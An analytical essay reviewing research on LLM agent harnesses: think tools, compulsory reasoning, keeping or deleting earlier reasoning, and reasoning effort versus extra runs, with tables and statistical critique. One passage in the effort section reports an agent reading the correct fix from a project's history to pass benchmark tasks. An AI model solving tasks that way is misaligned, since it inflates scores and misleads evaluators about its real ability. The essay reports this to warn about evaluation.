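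The score also doesn't measure how much a model reasons. OpenAI's o1 averaged 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort, so it overthought slightly less when it reasoned more. The judge had no access to o1's hidden traces and scored only its visible behaviour. This result fits well with ScrambleToolBench, where low effort was also associated with giving up early, at least for Gemini.

The format of o1's tool calls affected its success rate more than its reasoning effort did. Raising effort from low to high increased the success rate from 21.0% to 29.1%. Switching from calls written as ordinary text to the model's built-in function calling, still at high effort, increased it to 47.7% and lowered the overthinking score to 1.05. Some apparent reasoning faults may therefore have come from the interface. A harness can also block some of this behaviour directly, by running only the first of several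 dependent actions or by keeping a task open until the agent has run the tests on its latest edit.

The paper's most persuasive result comes from comparing runs of the same task, which holds difficulty constant. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice on each bug at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% of the bugs, compared with 21.0% for a single low-effort run, so the score helps identify the better attempt. The score could be helping only by rejecting runs that stopped without a fix, but that would still be useful.

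| Method | Bugs solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One low-effort run | 21.0% | $400 |
| Better-scored of two low-effort runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scored of three low-effort runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One high-effort run | 29.1% | $1,400 |

According to the abstract, this method improves performance by almost 30% while cutting costs by 43%, but the two figures have different baselines. Two low-effort runs solve 30% more bugs than one, at twice the cost. They cost 43% less than a high-effort run, but solve slightly fewer bugs. The costs listed for two and three low-effort runs are exact multiples of the $400 for one, so they apparently exclude the cost of the judge, which had to read every trajectory in full.

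## Requiring a separate thinking step

The "think" tool lets an agent reason about tool results in the middle of a run by writing a note that the customer never sees. As Willison remarks, the tool itself does nothing, but the note stays in the context, so the agent can still read it ten messages later.

Every thought requires an extra request to the model. If the harness counts thoughts as actions, they also use up the step limit. Under τ-bench's original limit of 30 actions, an agent that had to think before every reply and tool call would then have only 15 actions left for replies and tool calls.

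### The tool with and without worked examples

Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose built-in reasoning at the time happened only before the response. The post omits the number of runs, but the scores are all consistent with five runs of each task. Assuming five runs, the last column below shows pass^5, the share of tasks solved in every run, as a number of tasks.

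| Condition | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 | Tasks solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no reasoning | 33.2% | 20.6% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 5 of 50 |
| Airline, built-in reasoning | 41.2% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 8 of 50 |
| Airline, think tool | 40.4% | 25.4% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 5 of 50 |
| Airline, think tool and added prompt | 58.4% | 44.4% | 38.4% | 35.6% | 34.0% | 17 of 50 |
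| Shop, no reasoning | 78.3% | 69.5% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 58.3% | 67 of 115 |
| Shop, built-in reasoning | 77.0% | 68.1% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 54.8% | 63 of 115 |
| Shop, think tool | 81.2% | 73.5% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 72 of 115 |

In the airline tests, the tool alone raised the average success rate by seven points, but this advantage shrank with each additional successful run required. The agent solved no more tasks in all five runs than it had without the tool. Anthropic's claim that the improvements lasted up to pass^5 is true for the shop tests and for the version with the added prompt, but false for the tool alone in the airline tests.

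The post's text also gives different airline averages from its table. In the text, the average is 57.0% with the tool and prompt and 37.0% for the baseline, a relative improvement of 54%. The improvement would be 76% using the table's figures.

Most of the airline gain came with the prompt, which told the agent to use the thinking tool after receiving results from other tools, before acting or replying to the customer. In each thought, the agent had to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the necessary information, and verify that its plan complied with the policy. The prompt also included two worked examples. In one, a customer wants three tickets with two checked bags each. A regular member gets one free bag per passenger, so the customer owes $150 for the other three bags. The second example goes through the conditions for cancelling a flight.

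Besides teaching the agent how to think, this prompt repeated some of the airline's most error-prone rules, with the arithmetic already done for one of them. Anthropic did not test the same prompt without the tool, so the results don't show how much the agent benefited from having a place to think and how much from seeing the baggage rules again. The prompt was also "optimized" for this airline, so it is unclear how well it would have done on tasks that weren't used to write it.

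Anthropic compared 30 software repair samples with a think tool to 144 without one and found an average improvement of 1.6% with the tool. The effect size was 1.47 standard deviations, which puts one standard deviation at about 1.1 points. Scores on single tasks would vary far more than that, so each sample was probably a pass over the whole benchmark. The gain looks real but small. Anthropic expected no benefit where the agent makes a single tool call, makes several calls in parallel or has few rules to follow.

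### Thinking before every action

In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made the thinking step compulsory. They prompted the agent to call the think function before every other action, including every reply to the customer, and said this was "at the HIGHEST priority". In a second set of experiments, the agent had no think function and wrote its thought as ordinary text before each action, in the style of ReAct. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's success rate on the two τ-bench domains.

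| Model | Shop, think function | Airline, think function | Shop, written thought | Airline, written thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | −6.0 | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o | −6.2 | −2.0 | −0.3 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −37.0 | −38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −6.7 | +3.8 | −3.9 | +4.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.1 | −14.0 | −6.1 | +16.0 |

The function hurt in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Li and colleagues say that the pattern persists with written thoughts, but their own figures don't bear this out at the airline, where four of these six models improved and only GPT-4o got worse. (A seventh model, Qwen3-30B, also gained six points there, though it lost 32 in the shop.)

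The two methods differed most clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost more than half of its successes when it had to think by calling a function and none when it wrote the same kind of thought as text. The problem probably had to do with the compulsory call, and a developer could check the logs for missing replies, repeated thoughts or runs that hit the step limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are also reasoning models, so the experiment added a second round of thinking to the one they already do.

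Most of the other differences are small given the number of tasks. Judging by the percentages, each task seems to have been run once, so GPT-4.1's six-point drop on the 50 airline tasks amounts to three more failed tasks.

Li and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Thinking Is Not Telling*, with three runs per task and five models. In that version, the compulsory thought lowered GPT-4.1's pass^2 in the shop from 63.48% to 52.46%. Across the 115 tasks, both runs succeeded in 219 of 345 pairs without the thought and in 181 with it. This is much stronger evidence of harm than the 0.9-point loss in the first version. But GPT-4.1 improved at the airline and gpt-oss-120b improved in the shop, whereas the function had made both results worse in the first version. The two versions use different measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, neither version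 is a reliable guide to how a compulsory thought will affect a particular model in a particular domain.

### Does the agent tell the customer less?

Li and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that thinks in private tells the customer less, and the customer then makes a bad decision. In one shop task, a customer wants to return several items and cancel a garden hose from a recent order, but only if the shop can cancel the hose alone, which it can't. The agent without the think function warns that it can only cancel the whole order, so the customer keeps the order. The agent with the function asks the customer to confirm the cancellation without this warning. The customer agrees, and the run fails.

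The agents did write less. Replies of at least 150 tokens fell from 1.24 per run to 0.40 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from 0.64 to 0.12 for GPT-4o. To measure content as well as length, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split each reply into single statements and mark those that gave the customer information. The number of informative statements fell for nearly every model. They also had a person annotate 20 of DeepSeek's runs, who found a drop from 47.1 informative statements per run to 37.8, or 20%. GPT-4.1's counts for the same runs fell by 32%, so the automatic counts have the right direction but may exaggerate the effect.

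Brevity explains the losses much better for some models than for others. Gemini lost the most, but its number of long replies hardly changed (0.42 to 0.34, which could be chance). GPT-5 lost eight points on the airline tasks and wrote just as many long replies as before. Most of the loss in these two models must have had another cause.

The revised version includes a more direct test. Li and colleagues edit a reply from a failed run, before the agent has changed any records. One edit adds the information the customer lacked, taken from a successful run of the same task. Another adds material from the agent's own thought, and a third adds polite filler. This is a good design because it separates the effect of the missing fact from the effect of a longer reply. It can show that the customer needed the fact, but not that thinking caused the agent to leave it out.

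The word "telling" seems slightly misleading, judging by one of the edited runs. A customer wants to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots from the same order. The shop doesn't allow a return and an exchange on one order, but the agent never mentions this. In its thought, the agent notes that all three items belong to the same order and that the new boots are in stock, then starts preparing the confirmation without noting the rule. What the agent fails to mention is also missing from its thought in the garden hose case, and in the case of an airline customer who asks for nonstop flights, forgetting that the return flight is already nonstop. There the agent records in its thought that it has found nonstop flights in both directions. It offers a choice for each, and the customer needlessly switches the return flight.

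So in these cases the agent never worked out the information, rather than working it out and not sharing it. This may be because an agent without a scratchpad has to reason in its messages to the customer. When it writes out the current booking or the terms of a cancellation, it puts the relevant facts into the context and informs the customer at the same time. An agent with a private scratchpad may skip that summary and write only about its next move. The prompt encouraged this by asking the agent to think about its "next step". In a sample of the thoughts, more than half of those by the GPT models were plans for further actions.

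Some of the harm also depends on how the simulated user behaves. In a test of phone assistants, the user asks when Christmas is but wants to know how many days are left. The thinking agent gives the correct date, the user says thanks, and the run fails, which is hard to blame on the agent. The other agent mentions that its Wi-Fi is off and offers to turn it on, which for no clear reason prompts the user to ask how many days are left.

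As a remedy, Li and colleagues instruct the agent to interact actively with the user and disclose as much information as possible. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 64.0% to 67.0% in the shop and DeepSeek's from 52% to 56% at the airline, but made no difference to Gemini's at the airline. The gains amount to about three tasks at most. In the first version of the paper, they tested the instruction only on agents without the think function, so the results don't show that it fixes the problems caused by compulsory thinking. In the revised version, they also try a think tool whose description directs the agent to what the user needs to know to make an informed decision. Given the cases above, that seems more promising, because it changes what the agent thinks about as well as what it writes to the customer.

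### A scratchpad with no customer

If the conversation causes the trouble, a think tool should do better on tasks without a conversation. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, describe a harness for one such task. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle illustrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In the harness, five agents look for patterns and write up what they find. Five more agents read the findings, and each writes a Python function to apply the rule. The harness runs these functions on the example pairs, ranks them by how many pairs they get right, and submits the two best distinct answers.

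The agents that wrote the functions had an optional think tool. When Moghe and Chin removed it, the share of puzzles where at least one of the two answers was correct fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, a drop of 23 puzzles out of 400. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 2.5 to 9 percentage points. That interval comes from resampling the puzzles, so it doesn't fully account for how much the result might vary if the experiment were repeated.

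Agents without the scratchpad tool could still reason in writing, because the tool for submitting a function has a field for the reasoning behind it. The comparison is therefore between a separate scratchpad and that field. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that they can't tell whether the scratchpad helped by being separate or only by letting the agents write more. The model, DeepSeek V3.2, also ran with its built-in reasoning switched off. The scratchpad might have added little if that reasoning had been on.

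The tool raised the average cost per puzzle from $0.17 to $0.25, and the cost per solved puzzle from about $0.33 to about $0.43. The 23 extra solutions cost roughly $1.40 each, which is reasonable only if those puzzles are worth more than the average one.

### Optional or required

These results don't show that an optional think tool helps and a compulsory one hurts, because no experiment here compares the two with the same model and the same instructions. Anthropic's think tool was optional, but its best result came from a prompt that also told the agent to think after tool results, before acting or replying, which is close to compulsory. The larger difference is in the instructions. Anthropic's agent had to check its plan against specific rules, while Li and colleagues' agent only had to think about what to do next. The choice between optional and compulsory thinking therefore has to rest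 partly on reasoning about where thinking can help.

Suppose that a written check could affect the outcome at a fraction $q$ of an agent's steps. With an optional tool, the agent already thinks at a fraction $f$ of those steps and skips the routine ones. Let $g$ be the probability that a check saves the run where it matters, and $h$ the probability that an unnecessary thought spoils the run. Leaving aside the cost in tokens, requiring the thought is better than leaving it optional when

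$$q(1-f)g > (1-q)h.$$

This example uses invented values of $f = 0.5$, $g = 0.2$ and $h = 0.02$. If only one step in twenty matters, requiring a thought before every action produces a gain of 0.005 per step and a loss of 0.019, so the rule does harm. If the developer requires a thought only at points where half the steps matter, the gain is 0.05 per step and the loss is 0.01. Requiring thought at a few chosen points can therefore help even an agent that would do worse if it had to think before every action. If the agent already recognizes the important steps, $f$ is close to 1 and the requirement adds almost nothing.

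A separate thinking step may impair routine actions in other settings too. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 controlled agents in simulated environments and thought before every action. Thinking improved perception and planning but appeared to interfere with the basic execution of movements.

For current models with built-in reasoning, the usual advice is to leave the tool out. On 15 December 2025, Anthropic added its note recommending built-in reasoning in most cases, and Docker's *Think Tool* calls the tool unnecessary for models that reason natively. As a lighter measure, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests a sentence that asks the model to reflect on the quality of tool results before choosing its next action. The guide also warns that wording such as "You MUST use this tool"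 can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overuse tools. Li and colleagues' prompt relied on this kind of wording.

A required thinking step could fill one gap in built-in reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides at each request whether to reason, and no effort setting guarantees that it will. Most reasoning tends to come right after the user's message, and requests that only process a tool result can skip it even at the highest settings. The airline agent gets the cabin class from a tool result, so it might not reason after receiving it.

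Forcing the think call through the API is a poor way to close this gap. Anthropic rejects forced tool calls on several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Where it accepts them, the model skips its built-in reasoning and starts with the call, so a forced think call would replace that reasoning rather than add to it. The harness can instead reject any call that changes a booking until the agent has written a check since its last lookup.

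The check should come before the agent asks the customer to confirm. In the garden hose case, a check just before the cancellation might still have caught the problem, but the customer had already agreed on false terms. The prompt for the check should name what to look for, such as the rule that applies and anything the customer doesn't seem to know. The harness can verify only that the agent wrote something, so for a rule as simple as the one on basic economy tickets, a few lines of code that read the cabin field are safer than a thinking step.

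## Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

After each tool result, the harness can send the model its earlier reasoning along with the calls and results, or it can leave the reasoning out, so that later steps can't draw on it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* writes the two histories as

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (r_t, a_t) \oplus o_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ the tool call, $o_t$ its result, and $\oplus$ means adding to the end.

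Suppose the airline agent looks up a basic economy booking. It reasons that it can't change the flight but that the customer's travel insurance allows a cancellation. It then searches for later flights to rebook. The table shows what the model receives at the third step, with invented token counts.

| Part of the context | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, tool descriptions and customer's request | 6,000 | 6,000 |
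| Reasoning before the first call | 400 | 0 |
| First call and the booking record | 600 | 600 |
| Reasoning before the second call | 600 | 0 |
| Second call and the list of flights | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Total | 9,000 | 8,000 |

Deleting the earlier reasoning removes no evidence in this case, because the policy and the booking are still in the context. But the agent loses its conclusion that the customer is allowed to cancel, so it has to work that out again or act without it.

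Over the three steps, deletion saves only 1,400 of 22,000 input tokens. The saving grows quickly in longer runs because the harness sends each trace again at every later step. With $r$ tokens of reasoning at each of $n$ steps, keeping it all adds $rn(n-1)/2$ input tokens, or 612,500 for 50 steps of 500 tokens. The saving in money may be much smaller, because providers can reuse their processing of an unchanged context (prompt caching), and Anthropic warns that dropping a block of reasoning changes the cached text from that point on.

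### The case for keeping it

MiniMax (2025) published the scores below soon after releasing its M2 model, because many developers' software was failing to send the reasoning back.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
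| xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a similar experiment but gives no numbers, and says the gains were particularly large in deep search and software engineering. The published scores support this for search, but software repair gained the least, at 2.2 points, or 11 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. MiniMax doesn't say how many runs it made, so a gain that small could be due to chance. The 23-point gain on customer service is much harder to attribute to chance.

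Three of the scores with reasoning kept are identical to the headline results on MiniMax's model card. The company may therefore have compared its best-prepared setup with a quickly prepared variant. It had also trained M2 on examples that interleave reasoning with tool calls and results, so deleting the reasoning gave the model a history unlike those it was trained on.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, found smaller gains with Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained to alternate between reasoning and running code. Keeping earlier reasoning improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, six in mathematics and one in science. On AIME 2025, a competition exam, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. Those scores average eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so the difference is 10 correct answers out of 240. On MATH500, where the model already did well, the relative gain was only 3.2%.

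These calculations are long, and the plan for solving them may exist only in the reasoning. The number that the code interpreter returns is of little use to a model that no longer has its reason for calculating it. Training matters too, because He and colleagues' training examples always included the reasoning from earlier steps.

### Higher scores after deletion

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, got the opposite result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 80 tasks from WorkBuddyBench, a benchmark of long office and technical tasks, with 20 in each of four domains. After every step, their software deleted some or all of the reasoning the agent had just written but kept the tool calls and results.

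| Reasoning deleted | Code | Office | Security | Web | Average | Reduction in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 62.7 | – |
| Random 5% | 59.8 | 81.1 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 54% |
| Random 10% | 55.1 | 82.7 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 61% |
| Random 20% | 67.2 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 44% |
| Random 40% | 61.4 | 76.2 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 51% |
| All | 69.2 | 82.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 64% |

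Deleting all the earlier reasoning raised the average score by nine points, and almost two thirds of that gain came from the security tasks. But deleting a random 5% of the reasoning raised the security score by 20 points, nearly as much as deleting all of it. If the earlier reasoning were hurting the agent's performance, deleting so little of it should hardly have helped.

Wang and colleagues also tested their own method, which deletes the most predictable 80% of the paragraphs in each trace, on all 260 benchmark tasks. It did better than the baseline on 39 of the 60 security tasks and worse on 12. That split is too lopsided for chance, so bad luck in the baseline runs is not a good explanation either.

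The software rewrote the history in every version except the baseline, so the rewriting itself, and not only the deletions, could have changed how the model or the harness behaved. Running the same software with nothing deleted would test this.

On the full benchmark, the method raised the overall average from 69.9 to 71.8, but scores fell in the three domains other than security. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average for the 200 tasks in those domains dropped from 76.5 to 72.1. A score based on only 20 tasks can be unreliable. The method raised the web score by 19.5 points in the smaller test but lowered it by 2.2 points over all 70 web tasks.

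### How a small edit changes a run

The last column of the table shows what Wang and colleagues call trajectory amplification. Removing 5% of the reasoning can't directly save 54% of the input, since the reasoning is only part of the input. Most of the saving must have come from the agent taking a different course. An agent that loses one sentence of its reasoning may call a different tool, get a different result and reason about that instead. It may then finish in fewer steps or spend extra steps on an approach that fails, and either can change the total input far more than the deletion itself does.

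Small effects can build up in this way over a long run. If an edit shifts the probabilities of the next action by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, it can shift the probabilities of whole runs by at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^K$$

over $K$ steps. With a shift of 2% per step, this limit is 64% after 50 steps. It is an upper bound, so the actual effect may be much smaller.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the edits. The model ran at a temperature of 1, where even runs with identical histories soon diverge, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated baseline runs. Ordinary variation could explain why deleting 10% saved more than deleting 20%. It is less likely to explain why every version in the table used so much less input than the baseline, but an unusually long set of baseline runs would have that effect, because every version is compared with the same set.

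### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is that deletion hurts only models that learned to rely on their earlier reasoning. M2 and He and colleagues' model fit this explanation, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash do not. Qwen3's standard prompt format removes earlier reasoning, yet *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it improved Qwen3 models by about 2% to 5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash retains earlier reasoning when calling tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), so Wang and colleagues' deletions should have hurt it, but they did not.

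Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They ran eight open models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, three times with the earlier reasoning kept and three times with it deleted, and grading was blind to condition. The effect of deletion ranged from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 51.3. Model size did not explain this range, since results for models with about 32 billion parameters spread over 51.5 points. The experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show whether training was the cause.

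Li and colleagues deleted only the reasoning from before the user's latest message, so the model kept the reasoning it had written during the current series of tool calls. M2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, lost their reasoning after every call. A model that works well without reasoning from before the latest message could still fail if its reasoning is deleted after every call.

The kind of task also matters. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task in which the agent can always work out the current situation from the history. The agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones, while a background process locks and unlocks files. The process announces which file it has changed but not whether that file is now locked.

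Without any reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. Reasoning before each command reduced this by 20.9 percentage points, even when the harness deleted all earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning reduced it by a further 0.5 points, which could be chance. In runs twice as long, keeping it lowered the rate more clearly, from 4.6% to 1.7%. Recomputing the state from the beginning probably becomes harder as the history grows.

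Old conclusions can also mislead the agent. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then locked the file. When the model acted without reasoning again, it moved the locked file 31 times with its notes in the context and 10 times without them. When it reasoned again with the notes in the context, it still moved the file 21 times. An airline agent that wrote "the customer can still cancel" an hour ago could make the same mistake if the 24-hour limit has since passed.

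Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes replaceable once its conclusions are recorded elsewhere, for example in a file. They restarted an agent from a saved point in an office task and scored the result from 0 to 1. The agent scored 0.87 with either all its reasoning or only the latest trace, and 0.76 without the latest trace. In another test, where the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, deleting the reasoning did not change the score, but the agent then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning.

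This account is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Deleting all the reasoning from the office task gave a score of 0.81 in one test and 0.67 in another, a larger gap than between keeping and deleting the latest trace. The account also can't explain the security scores, because a random 5% of the words would not consist of conclusions the agent had already recorded.

More runs would settle some of the disagreement between studies, because the smaller gains for M2 and the changes in single domains of Wang and colleagues' 80 tasks could easily be noise. Li and colleagues ran each condition three times, so their largest differences are unlikely to be noise, and at least some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models.

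### What providers require

Developers who use a commercial model often have little choice about whether to keep earlier reasoning. Anthropic requires them to return the reasoning with each tool result and recommends returning it for the whole conversation. Most of its recent models keep all the returned reasoning in the context by default, while older ones keep only the reasoning since the user's last message. Anthropic also offers a setting that clears old reasoning for developers who need the space.

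Keeping earlier reasoning lowers some models' performance, though the company says it has no negative effect and may be right about its own models. At least one of Li and colleagues' models did better without it. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* found that keeping Qwen3.8-Flash's reasoning in conversations without tools lowered average results on three of four tests.

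Editing the history has also become harder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the newest models return an error if a developer changes the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of reasoning. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models. It is meant to stop people from extracting the hidden reasoning to train other models, but it also affects harnesses that shorten old messages to save space. Developers can choose to drop the affected reasoning instead of getting an error. Anthropic advises against doing this for long because it can greatly increase output tokens, which is consistent with the extra reasoning in Wang and colleagues' test.

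Other providers have different policies. MiniMax tells developers to send all the reasoning back. According to Li and colleagues' summary of company policies, OpenAI recommends the same, Google warns that results may get worse without the earlier reasoning, and DeepSeek advises developers to discard it. DeepSeek's advice evidently doesn't apply to tool calls with V4-Flash.

A harness can also delete reasoning without its developer noticing. If it switches from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 partway through a conversation, the new model can't read the old one's reasoning, and the API drops it without an error. An agent that hands routine steps to a cheaper model would lose its earlier conclusions this way. To prevent this, the harness can have the agent record any conclusion that later steps depend on, such as why the customer may cancel, in an ordinary message or tool call before the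 switch.

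## Choosing between more reasoning and more runs

A developer who wants an agent to succeed more often can pay for more reasoning in each run or for more runs. More reasoning is easier to set up, since the developer only has to change one setting and doesn't need a method for choosing between attempts, but it doesn't reliably improve the success rate. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy was the same or lower at the higher effort.

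The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 cases include ties. Most scores also come from single runs, since some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. Two benchmarks have only 50 tasks each. If an agent solves about half of them, its score has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores can have a standard error of 10. A real gain of 5 points would then look like no gain or a loss in about three out of ten comparisons.

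If effort made no difference, higher effort would still do worse in 21 or more of the 36 comparisons about one time in five, assuming no ties. The result is therefore not evidence that higher effort does harm. It is some evidence against a dependable gain, because if higher effort really gave a five-point gain in every comparison, it should have done worse in only about 11 of them. Both calculations are rough because the comparisons share models and tasks. For the three Anthropic models, the lower setting was no reasoning and the higher one was a budget of only 4,096 tokens.

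### Tasks gained and lost

Newer models gain more from additional reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tested eight models from 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a Linux terminal. Each model attempted each task once at each effort setting.

| Model | Reasoning off | Lowest effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 70.8% |
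| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | 69.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | 73.0% |

Six of the eight models did better at their highest effort than at their lowest, by between 6 and 21 points. But three models did better with reasoning off than at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 16 fewer tasks at low effort than with no reasoning, and matched its no-reasoning result only at the highest setting. A developer who tested only two of these settings could conclude that reasoning hurts this model (off and low) or helps it a lot (low and highest).

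Higher totals can also hide losses on individual tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from its second-highest effort setting to its highest, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. At the highest effort, all eight models failed at least one task that they had solved at the lowest.

These losses can occur even if higher effort made no task harder. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving task A at either effort level, while higher effort raises its chance of solving task B from 20% to 80%. If the developer runs each task once at each level, there is a 25% chance that the agent solves A at low effort but fails it at high effort, and a 4% chance that it does the same on B. The developer therefore has a 28% chance of seeing at least one loss. Over 40 such pairs of tasks, the developer should expect about 12 losses and 36 gains.

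Running each task several times reduces these accidental losses but doesn't eliminate them. The researchers also analysed DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher effort failed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between its "high" and "xhigh" settings. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time at either setting still has a 24% chance of counting as lost under this rule, because four failures in a row are common. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur more than a third of the time. The researchers report that losses persisted at rates comparable to chance, so their warning that higher effort "frequently fails" on tasks that lower effort solved sounds more worrying than it is.

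The extra cost of higher effort is much better established. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, it cost 2.5 times as much at the highest effort as at low effort. On similar tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another software-repair benchmark, its average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The agent made nearly twice as many calls to the model, and each call had to process a growing context. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) similarly found, in 140 runs of two agents, that higher effort appeared to improve only some measures of performance and that its clearest effect was on resource use.

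Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Low effort can also end up costing more if it makes the agent fail more often, as Toh and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 5.

### What agents do with more effort

Higher effort can change how an agent approaches a task. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a software project's history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, its success rate was 59.1% at both settings.

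So all of Sol's apparent gain may have come from finding the answer. Other models still improved without access to the fix, including Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5% to 70.5%. The individual figures are unreliable because there were only 44 tasks, with one run of each, but developers should still check whether higher effort solves a benchmark in a way that would work on a new problem.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined this change in more detail in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, using Kimi K3, whose reasoning is fully visible. They ran it at four effort settings on customer service, software repair and general tool use, and classified what it did at each turn. As effort increased, the share of reasoning spent deriving conclusions from information already in the context fell or stayed about the same. The share that grew most was verification in software repair, retrieving information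 in customer service, and interpreting tool results in general tool use.

These figures are shares, and total reasoning per run was 6.6 times higher at maximum effort than at low effort. Kimi K3 could therefore have spent more tokens on deriving conclusions even where the share fell. The mix of visible actions changed less than the mix of reasoning, so more reasoning about retrieval did not always mean more lookups. In customer service, the number of turns stayed nearly constant and the agent reasoned longer between them, while in software repair it took more turns.

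Increasing effort from low to high raised Kimi K3's average success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Of the additional tokens, 69% went to tasks whose outcome did not change, and 27% went to tasks that changed from failure to success. Maximum effort brought no measurable improvement over high effort, and it cost 1.62 times as much on tasks that both settings solved. A judge model classified about two thirds of the reasoning at maximum effort as useful work, but an agent can do plenty of sensible checking on a task that it would have solved anyway.

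More reasoning can even lead an agent to look at less information. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed models in small teams where a teammate creates a problem, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact. They ran each test three times and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. The default in the table is the lightest reasoning setting each provider offers.

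| Model | Score, default | Score, high effort | Cost multiple | Tasks better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 82.2 | 3.3 | 41 / 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 79.4 | 4.3 | 27 / 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 78.7 | 4.4 | 33 / 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 4.8 | 36 / 17 |
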